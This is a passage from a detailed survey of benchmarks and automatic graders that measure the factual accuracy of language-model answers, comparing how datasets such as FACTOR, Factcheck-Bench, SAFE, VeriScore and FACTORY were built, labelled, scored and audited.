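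The paraphrasing in LLM-Oasis addresses a weakness in FACTOR, whose true completions are word-for-word sentences from the corpus. A model that saw a sentence in training may give it a high probability because the wording is familiar. LLM-Oasis also has a different mix of errors. In FACTOR's Wiki version, 42.8% of the false completions that annotators classified had entity errors. The LLM-Oasis prompt forbade changes to names, dates and numbers, as well as simple negations like those that made many FEVER labels easy to guess. GPT-4 did not always follow these instructions, and one of the paper's examples changes the location of most of the Amazon rainforest from Brazil to Peru.

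Five linguists checked 1,750 examples of each step, and all five judged the same 100 to measure agreement. They found that 98.55% of the falsified claims contradicted the original, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. Some of the others only replaced a word with a synonym, such as "wrote" with "authored". Fewer of the full texts passed the check, 90.36% of the true versions and 89.20% of the false ones, with kappas of 0.73 and 0.72. GPT-4 sometimes left out a claim or added information. For a test set of about 2,000 items, the team kept only examples in which no linguist had found an error.

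Scirè and colleagues used the test set for two tasks, judging whether a whole text was free of errors and judging a single claim against a passage that showed whether it was true. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on true items and accuracy on false ones, so guessing gives 50.

| System | Whole text, no evidence | Whole text, retrieved evidence | Single claim, correct evidence |
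|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 51.73 | 51.89 | 64.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.16 | 53.03 | 75.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.22 | 54.31 | 76.63 |
| GPT-4o | 60.75 | 68.02 | 90.78 |
| The team's own system | – | 69.24 | 93.30 |

Checking one claim against the right passage was far easier than finding one altered claim among about eight. The team's system is much smaller than the language models it beat, but it was trained on other examples from the same pipeline. Its narrow lead over GPT-4o may therefore come partly from having learned how GPT-4 falsifies claims, and might not carry over to errors that arise naturally.

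### Labels that depend on the corpus

The labels in both datasets are based on the rule that the corpus is true and whatever contradicts it is false. The linguists' high kappas suggest that people can apply this rule consistently. But annotators in both projects compared the false statements with the original text and did not check that text against other sources, so their agreement is not evidence that Wikipedia is right.

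In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) estimated how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. They used a language-model system to search for contradictions to 700 random facts from the English edition. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the 700. The true rate of contradiction is probably higher, since the system can miss cases. The rate of contradiction is not the same as the rate of error, because a contradiction alone does not show which statement is wrong.

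Such conflicts can reverse a label. In FEVEROUS, the extension of FEVER to tables, Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the "supported" claims could have been labeled "refuted" if the annotator had relied on a different Wikipedia page. Of the contradictions they collected, 54.7% were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. FACTOR's circumstance errors include changes of this kind. If one page gives 1985 and another gives 1986, a completion that FACTOR labels false for saying 1986 may be correct.

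### The habits of the falsifying model

The false statements also depend on the model that writes them and the kinds of error it is prompted to introduce. *Encyclo-K* (2025) uses DeepSeek-R1 to falsify statements from books, with a list of error types that includes reversed causes and logical paradoxes. A model's score on statements with one set of error types may not predict its score on another. Tests of automatic graders that use falsified answers have the same limit. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) adds errors to correct answers in stages and measures whether the graders give lower scores. A grader that passes can detect the kinds of error that the falsifying model introduced, but it may miss others.

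More seriously, a model may recognise the false statements without knowing the facts. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) examined HellaSwag, a common-sense test with a design similar to FACTOR's. The true ending comes from an existing text, a model wrote the false ones, and the tested model's choice is the ending to which it assigns the highest mean log-probability. They found grammatical errors or typos in 24.1% of the true endings and in 68.6% of the sets of false ones. When they removed the opening text or replaced it with filler, about 68% of models' choices stayed the same.

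FACTOR should suffer less from this, because a stronger model wrote its false sentences and changed only a few words. But FACTOR's fluency filter is fairly loose. A false sentence can pass while scoring up to 0.2 per token below the original, five times the winning margin in the invented example above. Results without the prefix would have helped show how much general fluency contributes to the scores, but Muhlgay and colleagues did not report them.

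Having one model write both versions can remove differences in style. Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MedFabric*, a benchmark of medical answers. A classifier that used only surface features told human-written truths from model-written falsehoods with 80% to 88% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 31% to 56% when GPT-4o rewrote the true answers and then made small changes to them to produce the false ones. But near-identical pairs can be hard to label. Three biomedically trained annotators reviewed 120 pairs, and 73 needed adjudication against the full source document. Of the supposed falsehoods, 85.8% were real errors, and the rest were additions that the source did not support.

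### Models that do not expose probabilities

To score a model, FACTOR needs the probability that the model assigns to a sentence supplied by the tester. Testers can calculate this if they run the model on their own computers, but many commercial services do not provide it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the GPT-5 series error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user on Google's forum reports that these models return no log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Services that do return log-probabilities may return them only for tokens the model generates, as a user describes for one OpenAI interface in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*.

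A tester could show a commercial model the same four sentences and ask it to choose, but the result would not be comparable with an open model's FACTOR score, which is based on probabilities. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the opening text from HellaSwag, OLMo 2 32B kept 74% of its answers under probability scoring but only 50% when it chose from a list. A model's most probable option can also differ from the answer it writes. In *Beyond Probabilities* (2024), the two matched less than 30% of the time for LLaMA-2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

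## Factcheck-Bench: model answers checked claim by claim by people

The false statements in FACTOR and LLM-Oasis come from models instructed to get something wrong. Models may make different errors when they answer ordinary questions, and finding those errors means checking answers that nobody designed to be true or false. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) had people check 94 such answers, most of them from ChatGPT. Like FEVER, Factcheck-Bench scores fact-checking systems. It labels each stage of the checking as well as the verdict, so a developer can see whether a system found the wrong pages or misread the right ones.

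### From an answer to a corrected answer

One answer in the paper states that the United States has had two black presidents, Barack Obama and Donald Trump. It gives their terms of office, Obama's birthplace and parents, and Trump's birthplace and earlier careers in five sentences. Checking such an answer takes eight steps.

Annotators first split the answer into atomic claims. The paper splits this answer into 11 claims, of which eight (73%) are true. Of the answer's five sentences, three (60%) are true. Some claims still contain more than one fact. One of them, that "black president Donald Trump" served from 2017 to 2021, has the right dates but a wrong description.

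Wang and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as an "atomic" claim is subjective. Their guidelines tell annotators to start from sentences and break up any that contain too much, but not to split too finely. For example, "January 6, 2021" should not become one claim about the year and another about the day. Annotators edited a draft split produced by ChatGPT. In 66 of the 277 sentences with something to check, they settled on a different number of claims from ChatGPT, usually fewer. They agreed with ChatGPT on the other sentences partly because they started from its draft.

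Next, annotators rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. For example, they name Obama in "He was born in Honolulu." They then decide which claims are worth checking. The guidelines exclude opinions and obvious facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. People will differ about what is obvious, but the choice hardly mattered here because the annotators kept 661 of the 678 claims, and the other 17 were opinions or not claims at all.

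The fourth step is to collect evidence. An automatic Google search supplies five passages for each claim, and annotators search by hand if those do not settle it. They then mark each passage as fully supporting, partially supporting or refuting the claim, or as irrelevant to it. For example, a passage gives partial support if it names Elon Musk as the head of SpaceX but the claim also calls him its founder and chief engineer.

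The line between "refutes" and "irrelevant" is harder to draw. A passage refutes a claim only if it states a clearly opposite fact. For example, a page describing Obama as the only black president would refute the claim that Trump was the second. A biography of Trump that never mentioned race would be irrelevant, although many readers would treat the omission as evidence. Language models also did badly here, with ChatGPT scoring only about 0.1 out of 1 at recognising passages that refute a claim.

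In the sixth step, annotators combine the passages into a verdict of true, false or not enough evidence. If sources conflict, they consider how many are on each side and how reliable they are, and correct the claim if the case against it seems stronger. The guidelines do not specify how many weak sources outweigh a strong one. The paper's example is a claim that land exists on Earth, Jupiter and Mars but not on Neptune. Wikipedia's article on land partially supports the claim, while a Reddit thread about a video game refutes it by saying that Neptune technically has a surface. Most people would trust Wikipedia over the thread, but neither passage addresses the claim's plainest error, which is that it places land on Jupiter, a planet with no solid surface.

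Finally, annotators correct each false claim with as few changes as possible and join the claims into a readable answer. In an answer about black presidents, they deleted the sentence calling Trump the second one. The rules would keep the true claims about Trump's birthplace and careers, even though these no longer belong in the answer. Wang and colleagues list this as one of the method's limitations, because when a central claim is false, the text that depends on it may have to be removed too.

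### How the team chose the answers

Because checking was slow, the team looked for answers that were likely to contain errors. They collected 45 known failures from social media and their own use of ChatGPT. The other 1,091 questions came from Dolly, a public set of questions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. ChatGPT answered these questions, and the team kept only answers that differed widely in meaning from the employees' answers.

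That made 1,136 question-answer pairs, still too many to check by hand. *FActScore* (Min, 2023) had introduced an automatic estimate of the share of an answer's claims that a source supports. Wang and colleagues applied it to the answers and kept the 70 from Dolly that scored below 0.2, along with all 45 known failures. They removed five of these 115 before annotation and 16 during it, which left 94. Of those 16, seven described procedures, six did not concern facts, one was a riddle, one was a broken answer, and one was dropped because the annotators could not agree.

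The ten annotators were students, postdocs and professors who were familiar with fact-checking. They worked in five pairs, each with 22 answers. Partners labelled independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed, and a third person joined them for the evidence stage. In an earlier trial on ten answers, annotators had found it hard to agree on how to split answers, what evidence to collect and what that evidence showed. Readers cannot tell from the consensus labels how often partners first disagreed. Those initial disagreements matter more for objectivity than the single dispute that was discarded, because a fact-checker can be marked wrong for a verdict that one of the two annotators originally gave.

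### What the selection does to the results

The automatic score was a poor guide to which answers were false. Annotators found a false or unverifiable claim in only 24 of the 55 Dolly answers that remained, compared with 38 of the 39 known failures. A low score can mean that an answer is wrong or that the search failed to find support for a correct one.

For 222 of the 661 claims worth checking, the retrieved passages were not enough, and annotators had to search for themselves. They judged 125 of these claims true and 76 false, and could not settle the other 21. Many of the true ones concerned specialist subjects or facts little known outside one country or company. But the team had used a similar search to select the Dolly answers, favouring those on which it performed badly. This probably affected the share of claims that needed a manual search, which could be well below a third for ordinary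 answers.

The main test of fact-checkers used F1 on false claims, where *P* (precision) is the share of "false" verdicts that are right and *R* (recall) is the share of false claims found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The team's own combination of GPT-4 and Google search scored highest on false claims, at 0.63. Its precision was 0.52 and its recall 0.80, so it found most of the false claims, but almost half of its "false" verdicts were wrong. The commercial search service Perplexity scored 0.53, and the other systems scored between 0.41 and 0.47. Labelling every claim false would have scored 0.33. These systems date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to what current fact-checkers can do.

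F1 also depends on how common false claims are. In this test, about 19% of claims were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, the best system would find 152 of the 190 false ones and wrongly reject about 140 true ones. If it made errors at the same rates on more accurate answers, with only 50 false claims in 1,000, it would find 40 of them and wrongly reject about 165 true claims. Precision would fall to about 0.20 and F1 to about 0.31.

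The selection also limits which errors the benchmark can test. Removing answers that describe procedures excludes mistakes such as steps in the wrong order, which can make a set of individually true statements useless. About a quarter of the claims in the dataset are false, but this share does not estimate how often ChatGPT was wrong, because the team deliberately looked for errors.

### Labels for sentences

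Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also had people check ChatGPT's answers for *FELM*, but had them label segments of the original text, usually sentences. They reasoned that a highlighted sentence is easier for users to follow than a list of rewritten claims. FELM covers world knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, science and writing. The world-knowledge part has 184 answers, divided into 532 segments.

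Crowd workers proved unsuitable in trials, so six experts, including some of the authors, labelled the answers. Two experts judged each answer, and a reviewer then discussed disagreements with them, as in Factcheck-Bench. The two experts agreed on 81.5% of the world-knowledge segments, the lowest rate among the five subjects. The final labels mark 28% of those segments as wrong. If both experts had found errors at that rate, kappa would be about 0.54.

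Wang and colleagues chose to check claims rather than sentences partly because FELM's experiments had suggested that fact-checkers find errors more easily that way. But those results were mixed. Without outside evidence, checking claims instead of segments raised ChatGPT's F1 from 4.9 to 11.8 out of 100 but lowered GPT-4's from 35.4 to 33.1. Even so, claim labels show more precisely which part of a sentence is wrong.

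*OpenFactCheck*, by Wang and colleagues, includes both datasets in a larger test. A fact-checker's score on this test still depends on how each original team selected and divided its answers.

### Which claims answer the question

Factcheck-Bench's annotators also rated how important each claim was to the answer, putting 419 claims in the top category, 227 in the middle and 32 at the bottom. The paper did not use these ratings to score fact-checkers, but Niwa and colleagues used importance in their evaluation. Their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, has two answers from different models to each of 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, with an average of 11.3 claims per answer.

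Its annotators gave every claim one of three importance labels, which the guidelines illustrate with a question about the capital of Japan:

| Label | Test | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Main | Answers the question, fully or partly, when shown alone | It is Tokyo | 25.2% |
| Sub | Gives related information without answering | It became the capital in 1869 | 65.3% |
| Irrelevant | Has no bearing on the question | Osaka is famous for its food | 9.4% |

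A main claim can be incorrect, and "I do not know" counts as a main claim. The test is narrower than asking whether a claim is important, which may help people apply it consistently. In the team's repeat labelling of 50 claims, the importance labels matched for 96% of them.

In the final factuality labels, 929 claims were supported, 250 were refuted and 559 lacked enough information to judge. Another 175 made no checkable statement, such as a claim that a budget is "large" with no figure or comparison. Of the claims labelled supported or refuted, about one in five was refuted.

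Niwa and colleagues' annotators could use only pages from approved domains that one automatic query had found, and they labelled 32% of the checkable claims "not enough information". In Factcheck-Bench, the retrieved passages did not settle a similar share (34%), but annotators resolved nearly all of those claims by searching further. The claims and sources differ, but the comparison suggests that many of the "not enough information" labels reflect a limited search.

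An exception in the guidelines can have the opposite effect. If no retrieved page mentions an event, such as an announcement by Japan's weather agency, annotators label the claim that it did not happen "supported". The rule is practical because few pages record events that never took place, but a poor search can lead annotators to label a false denial "supported".

### How the conditions change a fact-checker's score

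Niwa and colleagues tested six language models as fact-checkers on the 1,738 checkable claims. Four were open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers varied both the evidence and the information around the claim, for twelve settings in all. These are the macro-F1 scores when the models saw only the claim and the evidence:

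| Evidence | Four open models | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.444–0.490 | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| The passage that annotators quoted | 0.691–0.752 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| A longer extract from the same page | 0.569–0.670 | 0.701 | 0.718 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.458–0.624 | 0.700 | 0.705 |

When given the right passage, all six models scored within 0.08 of each other. With up to ten pages, the gap between the best and worst models grew to 0.25. The open models were less accurate when they had to choose among pages, while the two commercial models lost almost no accuracy. A benchmark that supplies only the deciding passage would not show this difference. Even the ten-page setting is easier than a real search, because the extracts always included the passage that annotators had quoted, if there was one.

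The open models did much worse when the prompt also included the question and the full answer containing the claim. With the quoted passage as evidence, LLM-jp-4's score fell from 0.741 to 0.370, and the share of claims it labelled "supported" rose from 54% to 93%. The prompt stated that the answer might be wrong and was there only for context. The researchers suggest that these models treated the answer as evidence for its own claims. GPT-5.1's score fell much less, from 0.776 to 0.714, and Sonnet 5's barely changed.

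The answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, so the researchers also tested whether it helped to give the models the date on which each label was valid. Adding the date changed scores by up to 0.063, and the effect was statistically significant in at least one setting for three of the six models.

With the longer page extract, all six models were less accurate on main claims than on sub claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points. The gap was significant for three models. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but was right on only 67.0% of main claims. GPT-5.1 scored 74.1% overall and 70.7% on main claims. Sub claims outnumber main claims by about two and a half to one, so a model can score well overall and still be weak on the claims that matter most to the user.

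The mix of labels is nearly the same for main and sub claims, so it does not explain the gap. The choice of questions might explain it, because main claims usually address the disputed rumour itself, while sub claims often add uncontroversial background. If so, the gap could be smaller for everyday questions. The benchmark's 85 questions, all in Japanese, are not enough to test this.

### What the labelling costs

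Labelling a claim can take seconds or minutes, depending on the task. In *MUCH*, which tests methods for estimating which parts of a model's answer are likely to be wrong, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) report that people judged about 350 claims an hour. The table compares the time one annotator needs per claim in three of the projects. The Factcheck-Bench figure is an estimate based on its average of seven claims per answer.

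| Benchmark | What the annotator judges | Evidence | What the annotator records | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| MUCH | A fragment of a short answer | A Wikipedia page that should answer the question | Correct or incorrect | About 10 seconds |
| JSFactCheckBench | A self-contained claim | Up to ten web pages | Factuality, importance, link and passage | About 3 minutes |
| Factcheck-Bench | A whole answer, split into claims | Five passages per claim, plus manual searches | All eight steps, including a rewrite | About 2 to 4 minutes |

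The claims in *MUCH* are far smaller than those in the other two benchmarks. Its software splits answers at punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of", into fragments of about five tokens. In "The first Carolingian king was Clovis", only the fragment containing "Clovis" is wrong. An annotator can read the relevant Wikipedia page once and judge every fragment of the answer against it.

Factcheck-Bench's annotators took 15 to 30 minutes to check an answer of 50 to 150 words, even with software that drafted the claims and fetched evidence. Without the software, a 120-word answer took about an hour and a half, and a 400-word answer took more than four hours. Finding evidence took most of that time.

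Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim for three independent judgments at $2.50 each. The whole job took 294 hours and cost $14,632, or about $50 an hour. At that rate, one judgment in *MUCH* would cost about 14 cents, so the difference in cost comes mainly from the work, not the hourly pay. Costs per answer vary just as widely. In *FActScore*, Min estimated that human evaluation of 6,500 answers would cost $26,000, or $4 each, whereas JSFactCheckBench cost about $86 per answer. *FActScore* checked biographies against Wikipedia, which is a much narrower search than one across the web.

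Dentan and colleagues estimated that people would need about 100 hours to label their data, even at 350 claims an hour. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 label it instead, for about $50, and kept only the 4,873 of 6,448 answers on which the two models agreed about every claim. This filtering made the labels more reliable. On random samples, kappa between two human annotators was 0.797 before it and 0.922 after. But it also made the test less representative, because the excluded answers were longer on average and harder for people to judge. Scores on the remaining answers may therefore be a poor guide to performance on answers like those excluded.

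One larger set of human labels, *FactBench* (2024), has 4,467 units from model answers, each judged by two people using Google Search. Later audits found errors in human fact-checking labels. People would also have to check the new answers from every new model, so developers turned to language models with web search to score long answers claim by claim.

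## LongFact and SAFE: long answers checked automatically by web search

Most automatic checkers of long answers build on *FActScore*, a method that people first carried out by hand. Min's team asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split each biography into atomic claims, and other freelancers checked them against English Wikipedia. A system's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over its biographies, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

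The definition covers only whether one chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. It assumes that this support is never in dispute, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Even so, when Min's team examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, only 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were mostly things that the relevant pages did not mention, such as a film credit for the actress Julia Faye, and three were annotators' mistakes.

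The team also built an automatic version, which estimated the human scores with an error of less than 2%. But it checked each biography against one Wikipedia article chosen in advance, so it could not grade answers on arbitrary subjects.

### From Wikipedia to web search

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed that restriction in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The paper introduced LongFact, a set of prompts for testing models, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a program for grading the answers. According to DailyAI, GPT-4 wrote all 2,280 of LongFact's prompts, which cover 38 topics, and SAFE used GPT-3.5-turbo to check the answers.

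Suppose a model has written about the Eiffel Tower, "It opened in 1889 and was the world's tallest structure until 1930." SAFE handles the sentence in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into two claims, one about the opening and one about the height.
2. It replaces "it" with "the Eiffel Tower", so that each claim makes sense alone.
3. It drops claims that have no bearing on the prompt. The paper's example is a remark, in an answer about the tower, that the Nile is in Egypt.
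4. For each remaining claim, it sends queries to Google Search and reads the results.
5. It reasons over the results and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

LongFact has no reference answers. The search results take their place, so a grade depends partly on what Google returns that day.

Because a model writes LongFact's prompts, it is easy to produce more of them, but a new batch may be easier or harder than the original. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026 and found that scores for identical models shifted by about 19 points.

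### F1@K: counting length as well as accuracy

Because the share of supported claims, or precision, favours short, safe answers, Wei and colleagues combined it with a measure of how much the answer contains. For an answer with *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims,

P = S / (S + N)

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

where *K* is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for length. If nothing is supported, the score is 0.

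An answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 40/50 = 0.80. At K = 64, R is 40/64 = 0.625, and F1@64 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.625 / 1.425, or about 0.70. At K = 178, R falls to about 0.22 and the score to 0.35, although the answer is the same. The table compares this answer with two other invented answers.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@64 | F1@178 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
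| Short, no errors | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| The example above | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Long, less accurate | 100 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The long answer scores higher at both settings even though a third of its claims lack support. Whether it should score higher depends on what the user wanted, which the formula does not measure.

Testers also have to choose K. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) set it to the median number of claims per answer across all the tested models, which ranged from 11 for one set of prompts to 32 for another. A model's score therefore depends on how much the others write. In their tests, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 and a later one 43.5, a drop they attribute to shorter answers (about 9 sentences, down from 16). Amatya and colleagues rescored one model's biographies using values of K from different groups of models.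 Its F1@K was 0.442 at K = 5 and 0.331 at K = 29.

### Does SAFE outperform human annotators?

Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE did better than human annotators. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE gave the same verdict as the annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right 76 times. It also cost about a twentieth as much as human annotation, which would be roughly 20 cents an answer at the $4 FActScore gives for human checking.

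With a sample of 100, the 95% interval around 76% runs from about 68% to 84%, so SAFE clearly won most of the disagreements. But Wei and colleagues judged the disagreements themselves and could use the whole web, while the human labels came from FActScore, whose annotators had to rely on English Wikipedia. If an annotator marked a true claim "not supported" because Wikipedia omits it, the re-check would count that label as a mistake even though the annotator had followed the instructions.

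This difference in evidence probably explains much of the disagreement. When two FActScore annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which system wrote the biographies, so they are unlikely to have been careless on a quarter of their verdicts.

The re-check also left out the claims on which SAFE and the annotators agreed, and both may have been wrong about some of those. If every shared verdict was right and the sample was typical, SAFE was right on about 93% of all claims (72% + 0.76 × 28%) and the annotators on at most 79%. Any shared errors would lower both figures.

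Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of inflated claims, objected to the word "superhuman", suggesting in a comment quoted by VentureBeat that it might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". FActScore's annotators were freelancers on $15 to $25 an hour, and nobody compared SAFE with professional fact-checkers. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a cheap language model with Google did better than freelancers with Wikipedia, when judged by what the open web supports. That result is still useful to anyone with thousands of answers to grade.

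The result is also limited to biographies, the only kind of text on which Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with people, as Song and colleagues point out. Biographies are full of names and dates that a search can confirm. Other material can be much harder to check. The University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* reports that the best traditional fact-checker scored 58.5% on claims from research reports.

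### VeriScore and the meaning of "unsupported"

Song and colleagues also found problems in SAFE's early steps. When they ran its extraction on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of the 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. SAFE also split sentences too finely, so an answer can earn credit several times for almost the same fact. From one remark about Longwood House, it extracted separate claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

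VeriScore, an alternative to SAFE, extracts only verifiable claims and leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. For each sentence, the extracting model also receives up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns during extraction. VeriScore uses each claim as the search query and compares it with up to ten results. Three people compared the two methods' claim lists for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments.

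To see what a checker should conclude from such searches, Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using the search results alone. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. The other 42.2% were inconclusive, usually because the results didn't mention part of the claim. Contradictions were so rare that the team merged them with the inconclusive claims under the label "unsupported". Only nine of the 144 claims with that label conflicted with the evidence.

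Song and colleagues then searched further for evidence on 15 of the inconclusive claims. They confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, judged two too vague to check, and could not settle the other 11. A VeriScore precision of 60% therefore means that a language model reading the results of a quick search did not confirm the other 40% of claims, which are not necessarily false.

VeriScore also gave some evidence on whether model rankings generalise across kinds of prompt. GPT-4o had the highest average of 16 models across six kinds of prompt, but the order of the other models varied from one kind to another. Song and colleagues compared the ranking on each kind with the ranking by overall average, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.83 for biographies to 0.56 for ordinary requests that users had put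 to ChatGPT.

Researchers still use VeriScore, but sometimes with different models, so the VeriScores in two papers may come from different automatic graders. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore's F1 as its main measure and runs the pipeline on GPT-5, whereas Song and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-4o and smaller models trained on their output.

### FactBench: prompts that drew errors from chatbots

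A model wrote LongFact's prompts, which are tidy requests for information. *FactBench* instead takes its prompts from a large public collection of people's conversations with chatbots. It grouped 294,333 distinct English prompts by topic and discarded the 48.5% that fitted no group. It kept prompts whose answers a search could check, and used two language models to rate how clear and widely useful each one was. It then graded the chatbots' original answers.

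Their grader, VERIFY, sorts the parts of an answer into types such as facts, instructions and disclaimers, and checks only the factual statements. It can revise its search query over five rounds. It then labels each statement supported, unsupported or undecidable. Undecidable statements are those that are vague, partly right or missing from the search results. For example, the claim that the gap in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small" can't be settled without deciding what counts as small.

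To pick the prompts that drew the most errors, the builders gave each answer a hallucination score:

H = (U + 0.5D) / √V

where *U* is the number of unsupported statements, *D* the number of undecidable ones and *V* the number checked. They divided by the square root of V so that a mass of correct statements would not hide the errors. This has a side effect. An answer with 25 statements, of which 4 are unsupported and 2 undecidable, scores (4 + 1) / 5 = 1. An answer four times as long with the same proportions scores (16 + 4) / 10 = 2. The rule therefore favours prompts that draw long answers as well as prompts that draw inaccurate ones.

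The finished benchmark has 1,000 prompts in three tiers: 532 hard, 332 moderate and 136 easy. The strongest chatbots in the collection, such as GPT-4, made errors on the hard prompts, while weaker chatbots made errors on the moderate and easy ones. All four models in the main test scored higher on the easy tier than on the hard one with every grader the builders used.

The choice of grader mattered far more than the choice of model. These are the shares of supported claims in the answers to the hard prompts:

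| Grader | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FActScore | 57.1% | 55.5% | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| SAFE | 67.4% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| VERIFY | 75.7% | 73.8% | 70.1% | 68.6% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 87.4% | 84.1% | 82.8% | 83.8% |

Factcheck-GPT, the checker that Wang and colleagues built alongside their human-labelled answers, uses the language model's own knowledge when a search finds nothing. VERIFY labels such claims undecidable, which lowers the scores it gives. It scored the larger Llama model below the smaller one. The larger model had fewer unsupported claims but more undecidable ones, mainly because it used more adjectives like "solid" and "well-known", so a different writing style could have changed its rank.

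It is unclear which grader is best, even when graders are compared with human labels. Two annotators judged each claim in 160 answers and agreed on 85.9% of the verdicts, a kappa of 0.57. Factcheck-GPT generally matched their verdicts on individual claims more often than VERIFY did, but VERIFY's scores for whole answers correlated better with the annotators' scores.

### WildHallucinations: subjects that Wikipedia leaves out

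FActScore tested only people with Wikipedia pages, but chatbot users ask about many other things. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) collected 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from real conversations. Google searches returned no Wikipedia page for 52% of the names. The researchers asked 15 models to write a paragraph on each name, then used FActScore's method to check the claims against web pages saved from those searches.

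All the models did worse on subjects without Wikipedia pages. Some of that gap may come from the evidence instead of the models, because these subjects probably have less coverage elsewhere too, so true claims about them are more likely to go unconfirmed. Zhao and colleagues removed subjects that had no usable pages left, but many of the remaining subjects have only a few pages.

The ranking depended on how refusals were scored. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported claims, at 93.4%, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4o. But this score ignored unanswered prompts, and Haiku answered only 73% of the prompts while GPT-4o answered 95%. Zhao and colleagues also computed a strict score, which gives an answer 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, including when the model declines to answer. On that score, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led by about six points. The strict score has its own bias,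 since an answer with one unconfirmed detail among 30 gets the same 0 as a wholly invented paragraph.

### FACTORY: prompts that people have checked

Even a good grader can't produce a meaningful score from a flawed prompt. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a LongFact prompt about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, and another about who Emilia Chico is, although no well-known person has that name. In FactBench's hard tier, 16% of the prompts contain words such as "best" or "top", which invite opinions. Answers to these prompts lose marks because nobody can find evidence for an opinion, so part of the tier's difficulty is unrelated to knowledge.

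Language models wrote the prompts for FACTORY from Wikipedia titles, and FACTORY kept only those on which Llama models had a VeriScore precision under 60%. 39 annotators spent about five minutes on each remaining prompt, checking that it asked for facts, that public sources could answer it, and that the answer would not change with time. They edited or rejected about 20%, which left 10,156 prompts. A further selection using Claude and GPT models produced a hard set of 421.

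The team then tested six models, giving each one retrieved passages. Annotators checked the claims in 100 sentences from each model on each benchmark, taking about 12 minutes per sentence.

| Prompts | Approximate share of claims supported |
|---|---:|
| LongFact | 90% |
| FactBench, hard tier | 85% |
| FACTORY, all | 75% |
| FACTORY, hard set | 60% |

People judged these claims, so VeriScore's errors alone don't explain the lower scores on FACTORY. The scores also reflect how the team chose the prompts. Filtering by VeriScore keeps questions that models get wrong, but also questions whose answers are hard to confirm by search, and people searching the web may fail to confirm the same obscure details. Annotators found no support for 40% of the claims in answers to the hard set, but this is weak evidence of how often these models err on everyday questions. The benchmark's human check also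 covers only the prompts, so each new model's answers still need a grader.

### An audit of VeriScore's labels

Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's labels with human ones. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims from six versions of one small model, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. For each claim, they read the text around it and up to ten search results, and were not allowed to use their own knowledge. If the results did not settle a claim, it counted as unsupported, as it does in VeriScore.

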